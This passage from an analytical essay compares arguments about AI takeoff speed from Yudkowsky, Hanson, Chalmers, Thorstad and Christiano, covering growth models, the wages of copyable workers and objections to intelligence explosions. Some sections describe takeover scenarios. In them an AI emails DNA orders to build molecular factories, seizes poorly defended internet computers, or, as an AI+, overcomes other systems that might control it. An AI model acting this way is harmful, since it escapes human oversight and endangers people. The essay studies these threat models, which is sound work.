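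An AI can gain immediately from rewriting software and from renting or stealing computers, while the gains from building new chip factories come later. If the immediate gains were enough to sustain its improvement, the AI would take off at the speed of software. Otherwise it would have to wait for the factories to be built, the kind of delay that Ord later called generation time.

Yudkowsky expected the quick gains to go far enough. In his illustration, the AI uses them to learn how to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, sometimes within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. These make faster processors, so the AI no longer has to wait for ordinary chip factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program that can't improve itself, has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, so that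 step at least did not require a runaway general AI. Most of the speed in the story comes from the later steps, which remain speculative.

### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle is the evolution of human intelligence. If each equal step in intelligence took ten times as much optimization as the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took from *Australopithecus*. By the usual dates, both steps took roughly two million years. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified" but reached about the same conclusion after a longer analysis.

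Good had used the same stretch of evolution in 1962 to guess at the cost of a cleverer machine. Yudkowsky draws the more limited conclusion that improvements did not become drastically harder to find between ape and human. Even this conclusion assumes that selection for intelligence stayed roughly constant. If our ancestors' survival came to depend more on tools and language, selection probably grew stronger, which could have hidden a rise in difficulty. Evolution also offers no evidence about difficulty beyond the human level, where an AI would be working. The argument makes it less likely that self-improvement would fizzle out immediately, but it doesn't support a takeoff in days.

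### Three modes of growth

Hanson's forecast starts from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. For most of that time the estimates come from population figures, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. Three long periods of exponential growth fitted the estimates well. A decade later he gave rounded figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*.

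| Mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |

The foraging population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million in two million years. That is a factor of 400, or between eight and nine doublings, so each doubling took a little under a quarter of a million years.

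If another transition followed the same pattern, growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, shortening the economy's doubling time from 15 years to between about three weeks and three months. Yet in the same article Hanson expected a doubling time of between a week and a month.

The shorter range seems to come from his 1998 paper, in which he treated the Industrial Revolution as unfinished. In the curve he preferred, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which the economy has not yet reached. Earlier transitions in that model, including the one from animal brain growth to foraging, sped up growth by factors of roughly 150 to 240. Dividing 6.3 years by these factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

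Hanson's other curve adds a stage between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. This splits the Industrial Revolution into two smaller jumps, and the next doubling time could be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years. Most of that range depends on how one describes the Industrial Revolution. Even if the economy doubled only every four years, it would grow nearly sixfold in a decade.

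Hanson tested both curves by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The four-stage curve predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The curve he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the shift to industry too late. He concluded that such models predict timing less accurately than growth rates.

Hanson's estimates of when the next growth mode will begin have varied more than his estimates of how long the transition will take. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, he thought the next mode might begin within about fifty years. In *Testing My Growth Model* he allowed a century or so, and in a later summary, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the next few centuries. Over the same period he kept expecting a quick transition, taking five years in one account and roughly a decade in another.

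The pattern rests on very little evidence. It includes only two transitions between human economies, and Hanson admits that the data on foragers and early farmers are poor. In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one builder of long-run growth models writes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal debate. Some critics think industry was the latest part of a continuous acceleration rather than a separate mode. Hanson tried a smooth accelerating curve of the kind von Foerster had used. Its average error was 10%, compared with less than 2% for Hanson's own curves, and it reached infinity in 2004. But his curves have more adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit easier.

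### Where the curve would break

Yudkowsky's best objection was that Hanson gave one growth rate, a doubling every month, for the next great innovation without knowing what it would be. If drug companies began to sell pills that each added five IQ points, Yudkowsky could believe that the economy would double every seven years. He thought a one-month doubling time must be far too fast for the pills or far too slow for a self-improving AI that thought millions of times as fast as a person.

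Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. It averaged over the innovations that might come next, which he agreed might bring different rates. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the estimate a poor guide to what would follow a particular innovation, such as human-level AI.

Hanson also complained that he was using well-tested ideas from social science while Yudkowsky relied on a new theory that Yudkowsky had devised himself. As Hanson read it, the theory implied that the largest jumps in growth came with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson's own list of great transitions leaves out writing, which he thought had appeared during the farming era without changing its growth rate. Checking whether growth sped up after writing appeared would be a fair test of the theory, but the growth estimates for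 5,000 years ago may be too rough to show a difference.

### The wage of a worker who can be copied

Hanson had a separate argument that machines would cause the next transition. In rich countries about two thirds of all income goes directly to wages, as he noted in IEEE Spectrum, while manufacturing makes up less than a tenth of American output. Even a miraculous factory would therefore change the economy less than a good substitute for human workers.

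Suppose an hour of bookkeeping costs $50 from a person and $5 from a machine that does it equally well. The first firm to use the machine can keep charging $50 and make $45 more an hour. While that profit lasts, the firm and its rivals add copies of the machine and undercut one another to find work for them. The price falls to $5, where adding another copy is no longer profitable. Customers will then pay a human bookkeeper no more than $5 an hour for the same work, so a full-time income of $100,000 drops to $10,000.

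The price falls because the machine can be copied. If the owners could make only a hundred machines for a market with ten thousand bookkeepers, the price would stay near $50. The owners would keep the difference as profit, and nearly all the bookkeepers would be paid as before. The result doesn't depend on self-improvement, because the machine never improves and nobody uses it to design a better one.

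Bookkeepers could look for other work, as displaced workers usually have. People can normally earn a living even when a machine is better at everything, because machines are scarce and their owners use them where they are most valuable, which leaves other jobs for people. But when owners can add copies at will, they can use machines in those other jobs too. Once machines can do all the alternative jobs for $5 an hour, bookkeepers can no longer protect their wage by changing jobs.

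Hanson built this into a standard growth model in his 1998 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs they are best at, and wages rise with the economy because doing one job better makes the others more valuable. Once computers are cheap enough to do any job, wages fall as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumed those prices halve every two years, so the $5 wage would fall to $2.50 after two years and about 16 cents after ten.

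The model also gives a growth rate. Let a be the growth of general technology, h the growth of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall. The weights α, β and γ measure how much human labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Then

growth = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Hanson set a at 1% a year and h at 1.5%, and computer prices that halve every two years make p about 35%. With α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When machines take over labour, α falls to zero, γ rises to 0.27, and growth rises to 45% a year. The economy then doubles about every 18 months, even though computers improve no faster than before.

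That is still much slower than the week to a month he estimated from history. Hanson called the model conservative because technology in it improves at a fixed rate, however fast the economy grows. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 makes growth accelerate without end. The variant shows that explosive growth is possible in such models, but its results are too sensitive to small changes in this weight to predict how fast that growth would be.

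### Owners and everyone else

People would still have income from what they own. Someone who held $100,000 in shares that grew with Hanson's machine economy and spent none of the gains would have about $9 million after ten years. In his 2008 article, Hanson predicts that a small part of the new wealth would let everyone live comfortably. The economist Bryan Caplan restated the conclusion in *What the Future Holds*, writing that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only enough to subsist, while people consumed well above that level.

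Rising share values do not help people who own nothing unless someone shares the proceeds with them. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) modelled an economy in which only capitalists and skilled workers save. They found that automation was good for growth but bad for equality, and that real wages fell at first.

Wages need not fall if people do work that machines can't quite replace, such as waiting tables for customers who might pay for the status of a human waiter. If such work kept a weight of 0.05 in Hanson's model, wages would rise with total output, and the economy would double every 27 months instead of every 18. Economists have since studied such work in more detail.

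*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* uses a simple production function to show that high wages are also compatible with economic irrelevance. Suppose output is K + √(KL), where K is capital and L is labour. Capital can produce output by itself, but workers add a little. With one unit of labour and 100 of capital, the wage is 5 and labour gets 4.5% of income. With 10,000 units of capital, the wage rises tenfold to 50, but labour's share falls to 0.5%. Labour's share can therefore collapse even if machines are not nearly perfect substitutes for people, although Hanson's falling wage requires them to be.

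It is less clear who would hold power. In 2008 Hanson expected firms to put fast machine minds in key positions of authority, which would push aside slow human committees and regulators. But he didn't expect a war. He argued that short and tall people trade with and marry one another, and that robots as well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us. This comparison understates the risk, because property rights protect owners only while others enforce them. Humans would be a small, slow minority that owned most of the wealth and did almost none of the work, so they would depend on machines for that enforcement.

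Hanson expected the first such machines to be copies of human brains. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate every neuron. He thought this was more likely to succeed than understanding intelligence well enough to program it. The first copy might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth might cost thousands or less. Language models have advanced much faster than brain simulation, but the wage argument applies to any machine that can do a person's job.

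The choice of machine does affect how sudden the change would be. Hanson pictured human tasks as a landscape, with the tasks people do best on the highest ground and a rising sea covering those that machines do better. A simulated brain would be about as good as a person at nearly everything, so those tasks would form a wide plateau, and a small further improvement would put machines ahead on all of them. Today's AI systems have very uneven skills, so they are more likely to overtake people at a few tasks at a time.

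### How one project could get ahead

Hanson listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices and if past success helps a competitor win again, and small if competitors need one another's products, share technical standards or can see what the others are doing. He thought the spread of information explained why farming and industry had left more survivors than the first form of life, which seems to have eliminated every rival. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added other conditions, such as whether an AI could seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs.

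Whether one project can overtake the rest of the world depends heavily on whether its rivals can copy its improvements. A project with a thousandth of the research capacity of the rest of the world would overtake it in just under eleven months if the project's capacity doubled every month and everyone else's doubled every fifteen months. But if the others could copy each improvement three months later, the project would never overtake them, because their capacity would stay 125 times as large.

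Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires both high returns on self-improvement and a single project that reaches them first. That project must also either keep its methods secret or move so fast that rivals a few weeks behind cannot catch up. Hanson's scenario requires improvements to be numerous and easy to copy. High returns could also speed up all the leading projects together, in which case Yudkowsky would be right about the speed and Hanson would be right that no single project wins.

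In both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's accounts, people would lose their relevance soon after human-level AI. They would probably have more warning and more places to intervene with many competing projects than with one runaway project, where the outcome would depend entirely on the goals built into that system.

### The two authors in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky has become much more pessimistic about that last question. In 2022, in what looked like an April Fool's post, he announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In September 2025 he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean the title literally, for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. Reviewers disagreed about how well the book makes its case, and Collier complained in *More Was Possible* that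 it doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

Hanson read it on publication day and replied at once. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he paraphrases its core argument as saying that you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing how evolution or training shaped it. His title suggests the objection that this argument would condemn almost any large change in minds, including changes in our own descendants. The objection concerns whether the future would be good, and gives no reason to expect people to stay in charge of it.

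In 2026 Yudkowsky found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still made giant mistakes in plotting fiction, though he considered it a big improvement on older systems. An AI could be that weak at fiction and still be excellent at AI research. On his account, self-improvement could therefore be well under way before any system reached human level at every task, and the lag after that point might be almost nothing.

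Hanson's wage argument remains untested. In *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (2026), Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, writes that AI does not systematically handle all the tasks of any job. One in five American companies uses AI somewhere in its business, and the job market is stable. This is consistent with Hanson's model, in which wages hold up while computers do few jobs and start to fall only when machines become cheap enough to replace workers outright.

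## David Chalmers: the argument without a date

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wanted an argument that relied on neither economic history, as Hanson's forecast did, nor a theory of optimization, as Yudkowsky's did. He spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York and published his analysis the next year. Chalmers thought academics had neglected the idea of a singularity, perhaps because it sounded speculative. He set out his argument as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion could see which premise they had to give up.

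Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean Good's loop, in which machines design better machines. He distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", in which machines only become faster. His argument does not require anything to become infinite.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers defines three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument, in which every line carries the proviso "absent defeaters", runs:

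1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. A defeater is anything, such as a war or a ban, that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems.

Good's argument started with a machine already far more intelligent than any human. Chalmers's extension premise adds the step Good left out, from ordinary human ability to a machine better than the best human. But Chalmers sets no limit on the cost of AI, so a machine that takes ten billion dollars a year to run could satisfy his first premise long before it replaced any workers.

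### Centuries, decades or days

To be cautious, Chalmers reads "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. "Before too long" is one "before long" plus two "soon after"s. He thinks "within years" would also be a reasonable reading of "soon after", and notes that some people would say "within days" for the last step.

The argument is valid on any of these readings, because the time limit in the conclusion is the sum of the limits in the premises. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from Chalmers.

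| Reading | To AI | AI to AI+ | AI+ to AI++ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 300 years | 50 years | 50 years | 400 years |
| Middling | 90 years | 5 years | 5 years | 100 years |
| Fast | 30 years | 1 year | 1 week | 31 years |

The date when AI arrives affects only the total time. The central claim depends on the other two steps, which together take a century on the cautious reading, ten years on the middle one and about a year on the fast one. A century is too slow for the central claim if people stay relevant until superintelligence arrives, but they might lose their relevance much earlier, once machines are cheap and better than the best people.

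Chalmers had views about when human-level AI would arrive, but his argument does not use them. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

The phrase "within centuries" sets only a latest date for AI, so AI that arrived in 2040 would also satisfy it. In a commentary on the paper, Prinz (2012) instead read the time clauses as a forecast that AI++ would not come in the lifetime of anyone then alive, unless people found ways to extend life dramatically.

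Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), made a similarly minimal argument in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012). They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They explicitly did not assume that intelligent machines would be conscious, that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends are exponential, or even that AI progress would speed up rather than slow down. Objections to Kurzweil's curves therefore don't apply to their argument. They thought an intelligence explosion likely because many different paths could lead to one, whereas a forecast from a single trend fails if that trend breaks.

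### Reaching human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and an emulated brain would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

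Several philosophers deny that any ordinary computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers answers that AI need not be an ordinary computer. Others, such as John Searle, deny that a machine which behaved like a person would have a mind. Chalmers sets that objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. He takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical, which nobody can emulate, affects how the brain works, but he sees little evidence for this.

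The argument from evolution is weaker than it looks, because human existence is little evidence of how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence. However unlikely that outcome was, only a species that had evolved intelligence could ask about it. Chalmers mentions luck as one way to resist the argument. But doubts about this premise don't affect the central claim.

### Extendible methods

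The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents can't improve the process to produce a genius. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. However, people could run emulations faster, modify them or use them to study how thinking works.

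He expects the other main routes to be extendible, because people can nearly always improve a program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution. If the first AI came from a method that was not extendible, he thinks that AI would help people find one that was.

The timing depends entirely on the word "easily" in the definition, because a method that is easy to improve will soon produce a better machine. Machine learning has produced today's language models, and developers have improved them many times, which fits his expectation. But models that learn by imitating people might become harder to improve around human level. Developers can get past that by training models through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, but this works less well for other problems.

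Chalmers writes that anyone who rejects the premise altogether must hold that people are at or near the limit of possible intelligence, or that the human ability to create intelligence runs out exactly at the human level. Either would be a remarkable coincidence. Progress that continued but took a century would be less remarkable, and nothing in the definition of AI rules that out.

### The proportionality thesis

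Chalmers supports the amplification premise by turning Good's paragraph into a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s intelligence to AI₀'s. If every machine in the series can make a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, then after n generations intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ.

Suppose δ is 1.1, so each machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. Then the series needs log 100 / log 1.1, or 49 generations. At two years each, that takes 98 years. At a month each, it takes about four. The induction shows that superintelligence arrives but doesn't determine when. To get "soon after", Chalmers also assumes that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain. Faster hardware shortens the thinking in each generation but not necessarily the building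 and testing, which Ord's generation time was meant to capture.

The induction depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural threat to the thesis, and they are also the weak point of Good's argument. He replies briefly that he expects a 10% increase in ability to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase larger. He notes that Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

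He also weakens the thesis so that it has to hold only for one type of system that people can build, rather than for all possible minds, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. Even if returns did diminish, a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects.

### Doing without "intelligence"

Many researchers doubt that intelligence is a single thing measurable in both people and machines. Also, if the induction works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. Chalmers therefore restates the argument with two capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that people can create systems with more G than they have, and that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. H is something people care about,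 and enough growth in G always produces growth in H. If, for example, programming skill is such a G and some kind of reasoning is such an H, both will explode, absent defeaters.

This version depends heavily on the link between the self-improving capacity and H, the capacity it is supposed to increase. The ability to write ever better programs might not bring the ability to make peace or run a company. Chalmers adds that the link can be indirect, because a system that isn't good at H might be good at building systems that are. For the central claim, H would have to include research, production and whatever it takes to hold power, and the link is easiest to argue for in the case of research.

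Chalmers also notes that the loop could begin below human level, with a machine that is mediocre overall but good at improving itself, although he thinks people are the clearest example of a system able to start it. In that case, most of the acceleration could come before human-level AI, as in Yudkowsky's account.

### The defeaters

Chalmers thinks defeaters are the most serious obstacle, ahead of any limit on intelligence. Some depend on circumstances. A nuclear war could destroy the necessary technology, or energy and money could run out, as resources do in most feedback loops in nature. But he thinks foreseeable energy supplies would last for many generations of AI+.

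He thinks the most likely defeaters are about motivation. People might not want to create AI+, or governments might prevent it. Cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point agreed, when he discussed this with them, that the government would probably not try to prevent it, because that would make it more likely that a foreign power created AI+ first. The machines might also decline to build successors, either because people designed them that way or because they saw that a successor would not be in their interests. A single AI+ that badly wanted to create better machines could overcome these obstacles if it came before other AI+ systems, which might otherwise keep it under control.

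Prinz observes that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of the defeaters. Chalmers's argument includes no probability for them, so it can't be used on its own to estimate the probability of superintelligence.

A defeater would not necessarily keep humans relevant. If governments enforced a ban on AI+ but let companies run as many human-level machines as they liked, Chalmers's conclusion would be false, but people could still lose their place in production and research. Superintelligence could also exist and leave decisions to people. Chalmers expected that in a world with AI++, its values might largely determine what happened, so he spent much of the paper on how to constrain them.

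### Thorstad's target

Chalmers's paper prompted a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. The best-developed later criticism is Thorstad's. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may get close to human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow.

He borrows a three-part definition from a 2012 anthology. A singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. In the version he argues against, the quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents, which grows until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and control human destiny.

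He stresses how fast that growth would have to be. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years, which he regards as often still too slow for an intelligence explosion. The usual model is hyperbolic, with a finite-time singularity. In one such model, used by Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

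The central claim requires much less. A lag of twenty years easily satisfies it, so growth that Thorstad would consider too slow for an explosion could still be fast enough to end human relevance.

The growth must also last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but projections now show it levelling off at around 11 billion. In the comments on *Summary*, a digest of the paper on an effective altruism forum, a reader asked why an intelligence explosion would need to last more than a few days. Someone, apparently Thorstad, replied that acceleration that soon stops produces something like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but not a break in history.

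### Five objections

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on the hypothesis's proponents, because the hypothesis is so unusual that it starts with a low probability, and only strong evidence could raise it much. One commenter on *Summary* disagreed about the starting point. Some economists think world output has grown hyperbolically over the long run, and a continuation of that pattern would not be extraordinary. But the data behind the pattern are poor, as Hanson's critics pointed out, so it is weak evidence either way.

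Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty FDA-approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort on semiconductors rose eighteenfold. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so it would remain if machines did the work.

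There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but this doesn't settle whether progress would slow in a self-improvement loop, where the supply of research effort also grows. If each doubling of ability also doubles the effort available, the outcome depends on how much harder each doubling gets. When each doubling takes 50% more effort than the last, it takes three quarters as long, and progress accelerates. When each takes two and a half times as much effort, it takes 25% longer, and progress slows.

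Thorstad's figure for semiconductors falls well inside the accelerating case. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over that period, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the research workforce, the next would have taken a little over half as long. This calculation is idealised, because twice as many researchers rarely get twice as much done and chips did not design themselves. Still, the figure gives little reason to expect a machine-run loop to slow to a halt. The numbers for AI research may be different.

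Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine tenths of the work became instantaneous and the last tenth stayed as slow as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Improving AI hardware means mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and he doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a strong reason to doubt a takeoff in days, but a weaker reason to doubt one in years, because a tenfold speed-up would turn thirty years of work into three.

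Physical limits are a related problem. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed circuits overheat, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any path to better AI to meet limits of this kind eventually. Chalmers agrees that limits exist but doubts that human brains are anywhere near them. Both can be right, since limits guarantee only that growth stops somewhere, while the central claim depends on whether it stops before machines displace people.

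Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a 2022 study which found that exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors in a top chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

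Whether the gains are linear depends partly on the scale, which is the problem Chalmers raised about measures of intelligence. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade improves linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds, and the two descriptions are equally correct. Even so, it is fair for Thorstad to challenge his opponents to name a measure that rises exponentially and also matters for designing better machines.

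### The case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad thinks Chalmers's defence of proportionality rests on a single example, Turing, and that the example is badly chosen. Turing worked at the very start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so his case can't show that returns hold up over a long series of improvements. The example also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

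Both criticisms succeed against the example. They leave the proportionality thesis with little support, but they do not show that it is false, and the restated argument about G and H avoids the confusion between intelligence and design skill.

His criticism of Bostrom is more damaging because it concerns facts. Bostrom assumed that a system's capacity would double every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and progress in software. That would mean improvement got easier as systems improved, which is why his model reaches infinity. But the effort behind Moore's law rose eighteenfold, so the historical record suggests that improvement got harder.

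Thorstad's conclusion has become slightly more cautious. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in the November 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published abstract. The later word fits his arguments better, since most of them show that the advocates have not made their case.

### The replies

The commenter on *Summary* who raised long-run growth also gave the most useful short reply to Thorstad. In the commenter's view, the best arguments don't analyse intelligence. They depend on whether investment in AI lowers the price of a year of research work fast enough for total research effort to grow faster than research gets harder. If it does, machines might not become orders of magnitude smarter than people, but they would do orders of magnitude more intellectual work, which for practical purposes could matter just as much.

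Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author replied at length in *Rebooting the Singularity*, which is half philosophical and half empirical. They urge people to take the hypothesis more seriously than recent critics have. They define it as predicting a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This is much weaker than Thorstad's version because it includes neither a gap of several orders of magnitude nor a break in history, so the two sides are partly arguing about different claims.

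*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a position between them. It concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but defends the idea that self-improvement could, within a short time, change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety. Ord's theorem also supports an intermediate position, since it favors Thorstad's view over the hyperbolic models but allows growth faster than exponential.

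Thorstad discussed responses to his paper on Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* in October 2025. He acknowledged that people had built models to answer him, but said that critics more often either agreed that there were better reasons to worry about AI or denied ever making such strong claims.

### Many cheap machines of ordinary ability

Even if Thorstad is right and no machine ever becomes cleverer than a good engineer, owners could still make more machines. If machine researchers began at 1% of the number of human researchers and doubled every year, they would outnumber humans after seven years and by more than 160 to one after fourteen. If they doubled every two years, reaching that ratio would take 28 years. Hanson's argument about wages applies to such machines too, because it relies on cheap copies, not on superintelligence.

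Two of Thorstad's objections hardly affect this scenario. Copying a machine requires no new ideas, so it doesn't get harder as the easy ones run out. Ten times as much hardware may make a machine only slightly cleverer, but it can run ten times as many copies. The objections about bottlenecks and physical limits do apply. If shortages of chips and electricity limited the number of machines to one doubling every five years, the same 14 doublings would take 70 years, too long for the central claim. Copies of one mind may also repeat one another's mistakes, so a research community 160 times as large would not necessarily do 160 times as much.

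Thorstad has already given part of his likely reply. On the podcast he complained that people now defend a "weak singularity hypothesis", without accelerating growth or vastly superhuman machines, and use the word to retreat from their earlier claims. He called it "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion", according to Into AI Safety. This is a reasonable complaint about people who change their position under pressure. But he also said that until very recently everybody had agreed on the stronger meaning, which is less convincing because Sandberg had counted nine meanings in 2009.

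In the paper, Thorstad sets aside "a variety of weaker economic claims", which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. One danger of runaway growth, he says, is that people could lose the ability to demand even subsistence wages in a market dominated by artificial workers. If progress is slower, he thinks plans to share technology companies' profits would still be important but less urgent.

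Thorstad would probably object most to assumptions about how powerful the machines would be. In discussing arguments for catastrophe without a singularity, he writes that a slower rise of AI gives rivals more time to compete and people more time to learn and react, and that arguments about less powerful machines need a much more detailed account of how they could do so much harm. Humans could lose relevance even if machines couldn't destroy anyone, but only if human decisions stopped mattering. Cheap, merely competent machines could do most of the world's work for years while people still set the rules. Whether people would keep setting them depends on institutions and competition, and Thorstad's five objections and Chalmers's three premises give little guidance on either.

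## Paul Christiano: gradual takeoff with the same end

Thorstad thought a slower rise of AI would give people more time to react. Paul Christiano also expected a gradual rise, but thought AI would transform the world well before it reached its full power. He founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

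In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a "fast takeoff", in which a small group makes a breakthrough, with a "slow takeoff", in which progress accelerates continuously. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely, but he also called an intelligence explosion very likely, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about what the world would look like just before one.

### Nineteen per cent a year

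Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes this definition and a companion prediction that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Hanson put the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years, which is 4.7% a year, and the world economy averaged about 5% in the boom after the Second World War. China's economy grew roughly 10% a year for three decades. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the whole world grows almost twice as fast as China did, and then growth rises to 100% a year. If doublings of eight, four, two and one years followed without a gap, output would grow sixteenfold in 15 years.

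Two invented economies show how the definition works.

| Year | Growth in economy S | Growth in economy F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 3% |
| 3 | 18% | 3% |
| 4 | 22% | 4% |
| 5 | 28% | 10% |
| 6 | 50% | 30% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

Economy S doubles between the start of year 2 and the end of year 5, before its first one-year doubling, so its takeoff is slow. In economy F, output grows by only 53% in the four years before year 7, so its takeoff is fast. But F's AI systems might have improved just as steadily as those in S. Output could have lagged because companies took longer to put the systems to work, or because developers kept the best ones for themselves.

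Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantage. Output is easier to measure than intelligence, but it doesn't show who does the work or makes the decisions.

### Why weaker systems should come first

Christiano's main argument starts from the premise that people usually work out how to build a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself. His second premise is that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power. He concludes that before anyone builds AI that can make the economy grow by 100% a year, someone will have built AI that can make it grow by, say, 50%. He thought the gap between the two would probably be years, rather than months or decades.

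He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before developers build an AI that is great at improving itself, they will build and use one that is mediocre at it. By the time the better one arrives, research will be moving much faster than today, and the new system will have less of a lead over everyone else.

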